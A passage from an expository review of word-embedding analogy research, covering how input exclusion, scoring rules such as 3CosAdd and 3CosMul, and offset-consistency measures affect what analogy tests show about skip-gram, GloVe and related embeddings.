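Shared character sequences help to explain why the gains are on word forms. With only three-character sequences, *walk* and *walking* share -wa, wal and alk, which cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. This leaves lki + kin + ing + ng- minus lk-, plus the difference between the two whole-word vectors. Subtracting *talk* from *talking* leaves the same five sequences, so the two offsets match except for the whole-word part, whatever values training gives the sequences. The offset between *jump* and *jumping* shares only ing and ng- with these two.

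Part of fastText's parallelogram structure comes from spelling, so its syntactic scores are weaker evidence that contexts alone produce parallel offsets. Spelling doesn't contribute in this way to semantic pairs such as *Athens* and *Greece*. In German, using only six-character sequences raised the semantic score from 62% to 65%, still below plain skip-gram, and lowered the syntactic score from 56% to 54%.

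### No analogies in the training

These results were striking because none of the methods was trained on analogies. Skip-gram trains on neighbouring words, GloVe on counts of how often words occur together, and fastText on neighbouring words and their spelling. Mikolov and colleagues plotted the skip-gram vectors of countries and their capitals, and noted that they had provided no information during training about what a capital city is. The task was also much harder than choosing between four animals, because the right answer had to rank first among up to two million words.

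The embeddings were never trained on analogy questions, but researchers chose the methods partly by how well the resulting embeddings answered them. *Efficient Estimation* states that its new models were meant to maximise the accuracy of the vector arithmetic. Pennington and colleagues found that adding GloVe's two sets of vectors together gave a small improvement, which was largest on semantic analogies.

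One possible explanation for this structure was that skip-gram favours straight-line relations because its score is a simple dot product. Mikolov and colleagues replied that vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, also improved at analogies as the amount of text grew. Neural training of some kind could still have been responsible.

### Analogies from plain counts

Levy and Goldberg tested this without any training. They represented each word by its row in a table of positive PMI values, which compare co-occurrence counts with what chance would predict. The counts came from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. Each of the table's roughly 758,000 columns stood for one word in one of four positions, up to two places before or after the target. Most entries were zero, and the median word had only 415 nonzero entries.

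Each coordinate in these sparse vectors has a readable meaning. To find what *king* and *queen* have in common, Levy and Goldberg multiplied the two words' vectors coordinate by coordinate and looked at the largest products. Most corresponded to the names of monarchs and royal families, or to *uncrowned* or *majesty* appearing just before the word. The single "royalty" coordinate of a toy example stands for many separate contexts in real text.

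With 3CosAdd, accuracy on the Google questions was 45.1% for the sparse vectors and 62.7% for 600-dimensional skip-gram vectors trained on the same text with the same vocabulary. Counting was therefore enough to solve many analogies, but skip-gram was much more accurate.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Levy and Goldberg traced part of the gap to the scoring rule. For vectors of length 1, 3CosAdd chooses the word X with the highest value of cos(X, B) − cos(X, A) + cos(X, C). One large term can outweigh the other two. Their example was *London*:*England*::*Baghdad*:?, for which the sparse vectors gave *Mosul* instead of *Iraq*:

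| | X = Mosul | X = Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with England (B) | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| Cosine with London (A) | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Cosine with Baghdad (C) | 0.244 | 0.206 |
| 3CosAdd score | 0.244 | 0.217 |

*Iraq* is more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, but only by 0.018, because Iraq and England are both countries. *Mosul* is more similar to *Baghdad* by 0.038, so it scores higher overall. In relative terms, though, the first difference is larger. *Iraq* is 58% more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, whereas *Mosul* is only 18% more similar to *Baghdad* than *Iraq* is.

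To make relative differences count, one can add the logarithms of the cosines instead of the cosines themselves:

log cos(X, B) − log cos(X, A) + log cos(X, C)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, and subtracting them is the same as dividing. The rule therefore becomes

3CosMul(X) = cos(X, B) × cos(X, C) / (cos(X, A) + ε),

where ε = 0.001 prevents division by zero. *Mosul* now scores 0.031 × 0.244 / 0.032 = 0.236, and *Iraq* scores 0.049 × 0.206 / 0.039 = 0.259, so the answer is *Iraq*.

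The new rule closed the gap. The 8,000-question set in this table is the earlier one on word forms:

| Vectors | Google set: 3CosAdd | Google set: 3CosMul | Word forms: 3CosAdd | Word forms: 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 62.7% | 66.7% | 54.0% | 59.1% |
| Sparse counts | 45.1% | 68.2% | 29.0% | 56.8% |

The smaller gain for skip-gram may come from how Levy and Goldberg handled negative cosines. Embeddings can have negative cosines, which would spoil the multiplication, so they first converted each cosine x to (x + 1)/2. This maps small positive cosines to values just above 0.5 and shrinks the relative differences that the rule relies on. They report that *Iraq* also scores higher than *Mosul* with skip-gram vectors, by 0.736 to 0.691, but those figures match the unconverted cosines. With the conversion, *Mosul* still scores higher, by 0.868 to 0.831.

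The sparse and skip-gram vectors had similar total scores but different strengths. Under 3CosMul, the sparse vectors got 92.7% of the world capitals right and skip-gram got 77.6%, but on past tenses the sparse vectors got only 48.9% and skip-gram got 65.8%. The sparse vectors gave *who* as the answer to 138 past-tense questions. Across both test sets, both kinds of vector were right on 53.6% of questions, and only one was right on another 22.7%.

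In Pennington and colleagues' experiments, 3CosMul almost always did worse than 3CosAdd, and positive PMI did very poorly on analogies. But they mention PMI as an alternative weighting for tables that they then compressed with singular value decomposition, whereas Levy and Goldberg used the full sparse rows. With one of the compressed tables, made from the logarithms of counts, they still answered 60.1% of the Google questions correctly, using 300 dimensions, 6 billion words of text and a 400,000-word vocabulary. So both groups solved a large share of the analogies with vectors made without a neural network.

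This supports Levy and Goldberg's conclusion that the co-occurrence counts already contain the relational information and that neural training preserves it. It is weaker support for the parallelogram, because 3CosMul does not look for the word nearest to B − A + C, and a correct answer under that rule is only weak evidence that the offsets match. For the sparse vectors, the relevant test of the parallelogram is 3CosAdd, which gave 45.1%.

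## How much of an analogy score comes from the offset?

3CosAdd excludes A, B and C from its possible answers. This practice, called input exclusion, prevents answers no person would give, such as that man is to woman as king is to *king*. But it can also determine the answer on its own, even when the offset contributes almost nothing.

The toy vectors from the first section can illustrate this. Keep *man* at (0, 0, 1), *king* at (2, 0, 1) and *queen* at (2.1, 0.9, 1), but put *woman* at (0, 0.2, 1), much closer to *man* than before. Then

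woman − man + king = (2, 0.2, 1).

The nearest word to this point is *king*, with a cosine of 0.996, followed by *queen*, with 0.961. 3CosAdd returns *queen* only because it excludes *king* as an answer.

If we move *queen* to (2.1, −0.9, 1), the offset from *king* to *queen* points almost exactly opposite to the offset from *man* to *woman*, with a cosine of −0.994 between them. The cosine of *queen* with the landing point is still 0.897, so unless the vocabulary has a nearer word, 3CosAdd returns *queen* again and the answer is scored as correct despite the reversed offset.

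### Allowing the input words

Linzen checked how often the ban on answering with A, B or C matters, using skip-gram embeddings and the Google questions. When he allowed every word as an answer, the word nearest to B − A + C was C in 93% of cases, B in 5%, never A, and some other word in the remaining 2%. He noted that people would also rule out A, B and C, but that building this rule into the solver provides no evidence about the geometry of the embedding.

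In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (2017), Rogers, Drozd and Li repeated the check on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. C was again the most common answer, and the right answer came up about as rarely as A or an unrelated word. They also report that in Linzen's results, accuracy fell to zero on nine of the Google set's relation types.

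Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, measured the drop for GloVe embeddings of three sizes, also on the Google set:

| GloVe dimensions | Inputs barred | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 33.5% |
| 300 | 71.9% | 19.4% |

Accuracy rises with every increase in embedding size when the input words are excluded as answers, but the largest embedding does worst when they are allowed. Exclusion therefore affects which embedding scores best, as well as how high they all score. When GloVe returned an input word, it was C 99% of the time.

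The size of the drop also depends on the relation. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, compared scores for the four groups of relations in BATS:

| Group | Example | word2vec: barred | word2vec: allowed | GloVe: barred | GloVe: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | *student*:*students* | 68.6% | 9.9% | 64.5% | 22.4% |
| Derived words | *bake*:*baker* | 15.8% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
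| Facts about the world | *Athens*:*Greece* | 19.8% | 20.3% | 28.1% | 12.2% |
| Word meanings | *sofa*:*couch* | 6.3% | 0.6% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

The effect is reversed in one cell, where word2vec scored slightly higher on facts about the world with the inputs allowed as answers. A likely reason is that banning the inputs sometimes rules out the right answer, a flaw that Rogers and colleagues found. In *snow*:*white*::*sugar*:?, 3CosAdd cannot return the right answer, *white*, because it is also B. Questions about colours, languages and animal shelters often have this problem because many things share a colour and many countries share a language.

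The effect also occurs with sentences. Zhu and de Melo (2020), in *Sentence Analogies*, built questions from sentences such as "I've never been to Amman" and "I've never been to Jordan", and represented each sentence by the average of its GloVe vectors. Accuracy was 81.9% when the input sentences were excluded as answers and 40.9% when they were allowed. Two sentences that differ in one word have very similar averages, so the third sentence can easily score higher than the correct fourth.

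### Rules that leave out the offset

If the ban does so much of the work, a rule that ignores the offset might do nearly as well. Linzen tried three such baselines, all with A, B and C barred:

- **Nearest neighbour of C.** This ignores both A and B. It succeeds when D is simply the closest word to C.
- **Ignoring A.** This looks for the word nearest to B + C. It succeeds when D is the word most similar to both, with no subtraction.
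- **Reversed offset.** This looks for the word nearest to C − (B − A), which is the wrong direction. It can succeed only if there are so few words around C that the direction hardly matters.

For plural nouns, the nearest neighbour of C was the right answer 70% of the time, and reversing the offset still gave 45%. Rogers and colleagues found that 3CosAdd added only about 10 points to the nearest-neighbour score. A question like *banana*:*bananas*::*dog*:? therefore mainly tests whether *dogs* is close to *dog*. But the baselines did poorly on superlatives.

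3CosAdd always beat the baselines, but by very different margins. Its own accuracy ranged from 13% to 90% across the 14 relations. Linzen also compared three skip-gram embeddings that differed in how many neighbouring words counted as context. Subtracting the margins he reported from the 3CosAdd scores gives these averages:

| Context on each side | 3CosAdd | Ignoring A | Nearest neighbour of C |
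|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The embedding with the lowest 3CosAdd score provides the most evidence for consistent offsets, because the baselines explain so little of its score.

These margins need careful interpretation because a question that the nearest-neighbour rule gets right may still have parallel offsets, but we can't tell from the correct answer. A relation with a high baseline may therefore be regular even though this test provides little evidence of it.

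Linzen's last check was to reverse the question, so that *debug*:*debugging*::*scream*:? became *debugging*:*debug*::*screaming*:?. The reversed words still form a parallelogram, so a pure measure of offsets would give the same accuracy both ways. Instead, accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For American cities and their states, it fell from 69% to 17%. That question is unfair in reverse because a state has many cities, but accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though each country has only one capital. Across relations, the changes in accuracy correlated at .72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline, which doesn't use the offset.

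Linzen's explanation was that some kinds of word are easier to retrieve because they have fewer close neighbours. Rogers and colleagues tested a version of this with GloVe and, contrary to their expectation, found higher accuracy when D had close neighbours. They found more clearly that accuracy fell as the distance between C and D grew. This may explain the first result, since a word without close neighbours is probably far from C as well.

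Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, used a stricter baseline. D can also be close to B, as in *banana*:*yellow*::*sky*:*blue*, where both are colours, so they ranked D among the neighbours of B and among the neighbours of C and kept the better rank. They scored each rank as its reciprocal, so first place counted 1 and second place 0.5. Over about 152,000 questions from four test sets, 3CosAdd scored 0.165 higher than this baseline on average, with large gains for some relations and none for others. This probably understates what the offset adds, because the baseline uses the correct answer to choose between B and C, which no real solver could do.

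Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, measured how much closeness to C and the offset each narrow the search, in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Identifying one word among GloVe's 400,000 with no other information takes 18.6 bits. On the Google set, closeness to C supplied 15.3 bits on average and the offset supplied 1.8. Closeness to C therefore typically narrowed the candidates from 400,000 words to about ten, and the offset narrowed those ten to about three.

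The offset often supplies the last step that turns a wrong answer into a right one, even though its contribution looks small. Montalvão also estimated accuracy from how high the right answer ranked. For common capitals, the estimate was 25.5% with closeness alone and 80.2% with the offset. The offset raised it from 1.3% to 46.6% for superlatives, but only from 42.4% to 59.5% for plurals.

Some later language models may use the same shortcut. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* describes a 2023 study by Stevenson and colleagues in which models such as GPT-3 matched 11-year-olds on an analogy task. Further checks suggested that the models solved some questions by associating the possible answers with C, without using A and B.

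### Schluter's wider objections

Schluter argued that the problem lies in how word vectors are built, before anyone runs the analogy test. Giving similar vectors to words with similar contexts explains why *Dane*, *Frenchman* and *Spaniard* form one group and *Danish*, *French* and *Spanish* another. It doesn't explain why the offset from *Danish* to *Dane* should match the offset from *French* to *Frenchman*. Swapping the vectors of *Dane* and *Frenchman* would break the analogy without changing the average similarity within their group.

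The swap proves only that similarity within groups isn't enough for analogies. Schluter concluded, roughly, that training leaves the pairing to chance, but that doesn't follow. *Dane* presumably occurs near *Copenhagen* more often than *Frenchman* does, so an embedding with the two vectors swapped would predict such neighbours badly. Training therefore favours keeping each word where it is, although this alone does not make the offsets equal.

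Her second objection was to rescaling every vector to length 1. GloVe's 300-dimensional vectors have an average length of about 5, and she argued that placing them all on a sphere distorts the space that training produced. Without rescaling, accuracy on the Google set fell from 46.2% to 20.6% for the 50-dimensional embedding. For the 300-dimensional embedding it fell only from 71.9% to 65.3%, so rescaling matters far less for that embedding than exclusion does. The drop could also mean that the lengths carry information unrelated to the relation, and that discarding them makes a real regularity easier to find.

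Papers on embeddings often include a plot of countries and capitals joined by nearly parallel lines, as Mikolov and colleagues did. These plots use principal component analysis to show only the directions in which the points vary most. If countries form one cluster and capitals another, the main direction of variation will tend to run from one to the other. Lines joining countries to capitals will then look roughly parallel, and they would look much the same if someone shuffled which capital went with which country.

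### Three parts of one score

Fournier and colleagues worked out algebraically where the score goes. Leaving lengths aside, the score of D is its dot product with the landing point, which splits into three parts:

(B − A + C) · D = C · D + (B − A) · (D − C) + (B − A) · C

The first part is the similarity between C and D. The second is the agreement between the two offsets, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The third doesn't contain D, so it adds the same amount to every candidate's score and cannot affect the ranking.

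For the toy vectors at the start of this section, the three parts of the score for *queen* are 5.2, 0.18 and 0, which total 5.38. With *queen* on the wrong side, the offset's part changes from 0.18 to −0.18 and the other two stay the same, so the total only falls to 5.02.

Fournier and colleagues found the same imbalance in a milder form in word2vec embeddings. They averaged the three parts for each of the 40 BATS relations. Agreement between offsets was always positive, but the similarity between C and D was almost always larger.

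The algebra also explains why C wins when the rule allows it. For vectors of length 1, D scores higher than C only if

(B − A) · (D − C) > 1 − cos(C, D).

For the condition to hold, the agreement between the offsets has to make up for the distance between C and D. The squared length of D − C is 2 − 2 cos(C, D), which is twice the right-hand side. If the two offsets have the same length, the condition reduces to a cosine above 0.5 between them, or an angle of less than 60 degrees. In Fournier and colleagues' word2vec results, the average cosine between offsets was about 0.30 for inflections and lower for every other group, and most questions do not meet the condition.

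Schluter, and Rogers and colleagues, supposed that A and B are so close together that B − A is nearly zero, which leaves C + B − A next to C. That is true in the toy example, but Fournier and colleagues found that real offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are a full unit apart, but in an embedding with 300 dimensions they can still be close neighbours, because most other words are even further away. Adding B − A to C therefore lands far from C, but in a region with so few words that C is still the nearest.

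An invented case with round numbers makes the consequences easier to see. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, the cosine of A and B and the cosine of C and D are both 0.5, and the cosine between the two offsets is 0.3. Both offsets then have length 1. Leaving out the third part, which is the same for everyone, the scores are:

| Candidate | Similarity to C | Agreement with B − A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
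| C itself | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A closer neighbour of C in an unrelated direction | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| An equally close neighbour in an unrelated direction | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the rule allows C as an answer, C scores highest. When C is excluded, D scores higher than a word that is closer to C, only because of the offset. A partial regularity can therefore be too weak to pass the unrestricted test but still strong enough to pick the right word from among C's neighbours.

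Fournier and colleagues' main reply to the strongest critics is that "word analogies don't work" can mean either that the test is a poor instrument or that embeddings don't represent relations as offsets. Linzen's 93% establishes the first but leaves the second open. Returning C shows only that the offsets are less parallel than 3CosAdd requires, and the parallelogram idea gives no reason to use that threshold to decide whether a regularity exists. Testing whether the offsets are more parallel than those of mismatched pairs requires a separate measure. When Fournier and colleagues made that comparison, they found regularities, mostly in inflections.

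### Gender bias and the barred answer

Outside the laboratory, input exclusion matters most in the study of social bias. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) argued that embeddings trained on news text had picked up gender stereotypes, and proposed a way to remove them. The analogy in the title became a standard example of biased software because it seems easy to understand without statistics.

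In *Fair Is Better than Sensational: Man Is to Doctor as Woman Is to Doctor*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) objected to treating such analogies as evidence of gender bias. The unbiased answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" is *doctor*, but input exclusion bars it because *doctor* is already in the question. The test must therefore give women some other word, however evenly the embedding treats the sexes. If that word is *nurse*, it looks like a stereotype, but it could come up simply because *nurse* is close to *doctor*. Input exclusion forces the same kind of error with *snow*, *sugar* and *white*, but here the error can be mistaken for a finding of bias.

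Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated analogies by searching for pairs of nearby words whose difference was parallel to *she* − *he*. This search could not pair a word with itself either, because a word's vector minus itself is zero, which has no direction. "He is to doctor as she is to doctor" could therefore never appear on the list.

Lifting the ban on returning input words doesn't produce a fair test either. The arithmetic is the same for *man*:*doctor*::*woman*:? and *man*:*woman*::*doctor*:?, because B and C are interchangeable in the sum. In the second form *doctor* is C, and Linzen's unrestricted search returned C 93% of the time. An unrestricted search would therefore probably return *doctor* even if the embedding placed doctors well towards the male side. It also tends to return *king* for *man*:*woman*::*king*:?, even though *king* is not neutral between the sexes.

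A quick check is to ask the question with the sexes swapped. If *nurse* is also the answer to "woman is to doctor as man is to what?", the first answer is weak evidence that the embedding associates nursing with women. A better approach is to drop the fourth word and measure how far each occupation lies along the direction from *he* to *she*. Bolukbasi and colleagues also did this, and that part of their evidence for bias doesn't depend on which answers the analogy test excludes.

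## Which relations have consistent offsets?

### What a fixed offset cannot represent

Some relations cannot have a fixed offset in any embedding, however good the text or the training. Suppose a single vector r represents a relation, so that B = A + r for every pair A:B that has it. Three kinds of relation then run into trouble:

- **Symmetric.** If *sofa* is a synonym of *couch*, then *couch* is a synonym of *sofa*. That requires both couch = sofa + r and sofa = couch + r, which together give 2r = 0. The offset has to be zero, so the two words have the same vector. By the same argument, *up* and *down* would have the same vector.
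- **Many-to-one.** Lyon and Marseille are both in France, so Lyon + r = France and Marseille + r = France. Subtracting one equation from the other gives Lyon = Marseille, and every other French city ends up on the same point.
- **Transitive.** A dog is a mammal, a mammal is an animal, and a dog is an animal. Going from *dog* to *animal* in two steps adds 2r, and going directly adds r, so r is again zero.

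Offsets in real embeddings match only roughly, but these results still hold in a weaker form. If the vectors for Lyon and Marseille are a distance d apart, then adding the same offset r to both must leave at least one result d/2 or more away from France. Symmetric relations lack a consistent offset even when only directions are compared, because the offset from *up* to *down* points exactly opposite to the one from *down* to *up*.

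Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) left synonyms out of their study of offsets, *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, for this reason. They added that similar words do not differ in any consistent way that an offset could represent, so we can expect only that the offset will be small.

One-to-one relations with a natural order, such as singular to plural or country to capital, pass all three tests. A fixed offset is therefore mathematically possible for these relations, but finding out whether they have one requires measuring the offsets between their word pairs.

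### Accuracy across forty relations

The Google set is a poor guide to how relations differ, because two of its five semantic types are about capitals and supply 57% of the semantic questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built BATS to be more balanced, with ten relations in each of its four groups. For the two groups about word forms, they left out words that can be more than one part of speech, such as *walks*, which is both a verb and a plural noun. They also accepted several answers where more than one is right, such as *mammal* and *canine* for *dog*.

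Their GloVe embedding scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. They also made embeddings from PMI values, compressed with singular value decomposition, and the best of these scored 22.1% on BATS. It had very uneven results:

| Group | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 45% | *student*:*students*, 71% | *following*:*follows*, 20% |
| Derived words | 10% | *create*:*recreate*, 24% | *life*:*lifeless*, 0% |
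| Facts about the world | 20% | *Athens*:*Greece*, 77% | *fox*:*den*, 0% |
| Word meanings | 11% | *up*:*down*, 33% | *player*:*team*, 0% |

The Google set also has hard relations, but its overall score hides them. In Montalvão's estimates for GloVe, accuracy was 69% for comparatives, but 5% for turning adjectives into adverbs, 2.5% for opposites formed with a prefix and 0.5% for currencies. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) found that their GloVe embedding scored 79.6% when they weighted every question equally, but 67.8% when they weighted every relation equally.

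Rare words may explain some of the failures, since *lifeless* and *overused* are less common than *students*. But Gladkova and colleagues found that pairs such as *provide*:*provider* had about the same range of frequencies as pairs such as *actor*:*actress*, yet accuracy was 2% for the first relation and 25% for the second. Their results also depended on how many neighbouring words counted as context. Widening this context window from two words to four raised accuracy on capitals from 69% to 79% but lowered it on people's nationalities from 19% to 3%.

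Even a simple rule like adding *re-* does not produce a consistent offset. Rogers and colleagues took ten pairs, such as *tell*:*retell* and *adjust*:*readjust*, and used each to complete *marry*:? in GloVe. Only *apply*:*reapply* gave *remarry*, while the others gave *marries*, *marrying*, *betrothed*, *eloped* or *fiancée*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same every time, so the different answers must come from differences between the ten offsets. Vylomova and colleagues suggest a likely cause in the similar case of *union* and *reunion*. *Union* mostly occurs in text about trade unions and *reunion* in text about social gatherings, so the difference between their vectors reflects much more than the meaning "again".

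### True pairs against shuffled pairs

As the previous section showed, accuracy depends heavily on how close D is to C. Fournier and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that need no search for a fourth word. The first, the offset concentration score, is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation:

OCS = [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(oᵢ, oⱼ), leaving out i = j

Here N is the number of word pairs and oᵢ is the offset of pair i. A score of 1 means all the offsets point the same way.

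A positive score is not enough to show that the embedding represents the relation. As with the plots of countries and capitals, offsets can agree simply because the first words are in one region and the second words in another. They can also agree simply because they end at the same word. If *snow*, *sugar* and *white* are equally far from each other, they form an equilateral triangle, so the offsets from *snow* and *sugar* to *white* meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5.

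The second measure, the pairing consistency score, deals with this by comparing a relation's true pairs with shuffled ones. Each shuffle keeps the first words in place and assigns the second words to the wrong partners. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen cosine between true offsets is higher than one between shuffled offsets, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 means every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one.

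In the toy example from the first section, the true offsets *man* to *woman* and *king* to *queen* have a cosine of 0.994. The shuffled offsets, *man* to *queen* and *king* to *woman*, have a cosine of −0.646, so the pairing clearly matters. In word2vec the contrast is much weaker. The last column here joins the first words of one relation to the second words of another relation in the same group:

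| Average cosine between offsets | True pairs | Shuffled pairs | Mixed relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.147 |
| Derived words | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.120 |
| Facts about the world | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.260 |
| Word meanings | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.093 |

For facts about the world, most of the agreement between offsets survives shuffling, and nonsensical combinations of relations produce even more of it. Judged by the first column alone, facts would look more regular than derived words. The pairing consistency scores put them the other way round in five of the six embeddings that Fournier and colleagues tested, and almost level in the sixth:

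| Pairing consistency | Inflections | Derived words | Facts | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| GloVe | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 | 0.550 |
| dict2vec | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.534 |
| Numberbatch | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.552 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 | 0.508 |

Dict2vec and Numberbatch use outside knowledge about words as well as text. The language models BERT and GPT-2 give a word different vectors in different sentences, but the table uses the fixed vectors they start from, one per word or piece of a word. Numberbatch has the highest score in every column, yet it answered only 36% of the inflection questions correctly under 3CosAdd, compared with 69% for word2vec, so the standard test would have wrongly ranked word2vec as more consistent.

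These scores also help explain Montalvão's finding that the offset supplied more information for facts (2.4 bits) than for inflections (1.9 bits). An offset that leads from countries towards capitals in general removes many wrong candidates, even if it doesn't lead from each country to its own capital. For word meanings, following the offset doubled the number of candidates, which fits the algebra, since this group consists of synonyms, opposites, categories and parts.

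A high pairing consistency score doesn't mean that offsets are nearly parallel. The average cosine of 0.295 for inflections corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. The offsets do share a direction, though, and averaging them brings it out. Fournier and colleagues show that the average cosine between the offsets and their common direction is

√[1/N + OCS × (N − 1)/N].

With 50 pairs and an OCS of 0.295, this is 0.56, compared with 0.14 for 50 unrelated offsets. The offsets for inflections therefore share a common direction, but a large part of each offset is specific to its pair. Neither measure accounts for the lengths of the offsets.

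Group averages also hide differences between the relations in a group. The group of facts includes both capitals and animal shelters, and capitals alone might score well above the group's average of 0.559 in word2vec.

### Sorting offsets by relation

If offsets represent relations, offsets alone should be enough to sort word pairs by relation. Vylomova and colleagues tried this with 12,458 pairs from 15 relations. They clustered similar offsets without using the relation labels, then measured how widely each relation's pairs were spread across the clusters, on a scale where 0 means that all the pairs were in one cluster. With word2vec, plurals and three kinds of verb inflection scored between 0.05 and 0.09. Pairs formed with the prefix *re-* scored 0.32, wholes and parts 0.40, and categories and their members 0.44.

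About 90% of the pairs like *accept*:*accepts* fell into one cluster. Most of the exceptions were pairs with ambiguous words, such as *study*:*studies*. Whole-part pairs formed separate clusters for weapons, dwellings and vehicles, so topic affected the offsets more than the relation did.

The researchers next trained a classifier on labelled offsets from nine relations. Its overall F-score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of the right pairs it finds, was 0.97 out of 1. It also scored 0.97 on wholes and parts, even though their clusters were scattered.

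The task was easier than it sounds because every test pair belonged to one of the nine relations. When Vylomova and colleagues added random pairs and trained a separate classifier for each relation, only 13% of the pairs that the whole-and-part classifier accepted were correct. The past-tense classifier accepted *turn*:*took* because it had learned that a present-tense verb comes first and a past-tense verb second, but not that they must be forms of the same verb. The shuffled-pair test detects the same confusion.

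Training on reversed and shuffled pairs as counterexamples helped a lot. For wholes and parts, the share of accepted pairs that were correct rose from 13% to 95%, and the classifier still found 84% of the true pairs. For the prefix *re-*, it found only 13% of the true pairs. Some of the success may come from memorising words, since a classifier trained on *animal*:*cat* and *animal*:*dog* can learn to accept any pair that begins with *animal*. When the training and test pairs shared no words, the classifiers trained on counterexamples still rejected most random pairs but missed many more true ones.

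Classification is a weaker test of the parallelogram model than it seems, because a classifier only has to find a boundary between relations. For example, a classifier that accepts every offset whose first coordinate is above 0.5 would accept both (1, 5) and (1, −5), which point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.92).

### Learning the target class

Drozd and colleagues made a related point about retrieval: when 3CosAdd fails, the answer may still be recoverable from the embedding by another method. Theirs, LRCos, replaces "what is to *France* as *Tokyo* is to *Japan*?" with "what belongs with *Tokyo* and *Beijing*, and is closest to *France*?" It works in two steps:

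1. Train a logistic regression classifier, which estimates the probability that a word belongs to a class. The second words of the example pairs (*Tokyo*, *Beijing*) are positive examples. The first words (*Japan*, *China*) and some random words are negative examples.
2. Score every candidate X by P(X belongs to the class) × cos(X, C), and choose the highest.

They compared it with 3CosAdd and with 3CosAvg, which adds the average offset of all the example pairs to C. For skip-gram embeddings, with 48 example pairs available for each question, the results on BATS were:

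| Group | 3CosAdd | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Derived words | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Facts about the world | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Word meanings | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

The gain for derived words is the most striking. The embedding clearly contains enough information to get from words like *bake* to words like *baker* in many cases where a single offset fails. Rogers and colleagues also found that LRCos did just as well when they allowed the input words as answers, so its accuracy doesn't depend on excluding them. It still did better when D was close to C.

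None of this shows that the offsets are parallel, because LRCos never calculates an offset. Its classifier is trained on a set of capitals and a set of countries without being told which capital belongs to which country, so shuffling the example pairs would not change its training. LRCos connects *Paris* to *France* only through the closeness of their vectors. Shuffling the pairs would not change 3CosAvg either, because its average offset is the average of the second words minus the average of the first. Both methods can therefore succeed on a relation whose true offsets are no more parallel than those of shuffled pairs.

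LRCos depends on the second words forming a recognisable class. Words ending in *-ness* do, but the second words of synonym pairs include *cry*, *automobile* and *faithful*, which have little in common. Its wrong answers often meet only one of its two conditions, membership in the class and similarity to the given word. For the form of *happen* that matches *asks*, it returned *realizes*, which has the right ending but is the wrong verb.

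Inflections are also hard in some languages. Drozd and colleagues got 28.1% accuracy on six sets of Russian noun cases with 3CosAdd and GloVe, and 39.4% with LRCos. Russian words have many forms, so each form occurs less often and has more close competitors.

### How strong is the evidence for each relation?

More recent work has done little to make the standard test more informative about individual relations. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) ran the Google questions on embeddings made from Wikipedia co-occurrences. When they built the embeddings from PMI, average accuracy rose with the number of dimensions and then levelled off. But an average can hide drops in accuracy on individual relations. In the earlier tests by Gladkova and colleagues, accuracy on 14 of the 40 BATS relations peaked between 200 and 1,100 dimensions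 and then fell.

The relations with the most consistent offsets are among the least interesting as analogies. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* points out that anyone can complete *try*:*trying*::*zoop*:? with *zooping* without knowing what *zoop* means.

| Relation | Evidence for a consistent offset | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| English inflections | Strong for a shared direction, weak for a full parallelogram | True pairs are more parallel than shuffled pairs in all six embeddings, but their average cosine in word2vec is only about 0.3 |
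| Derived words | Moderate | True pairs are more parallel than shuffled pairs, usually by less than for inflections, and single offsets rarely find the answer |
| Country and capital | Moderate | 3CosAdd accuracy is near 80%, but separate regions for countries and capitals could explain part of it |
| Male and female | Mixed | 3CosAdd accuracy is about 69% for family terms in the Google set and 25% for the BATS pairs, with different embeddings |
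| Occupations, colours and languages | Weak | Many words share one answer, which rules out an exact offset |
| Categories and parts | Weak | Offsets scatter across clusters, and those for parts group by topic |
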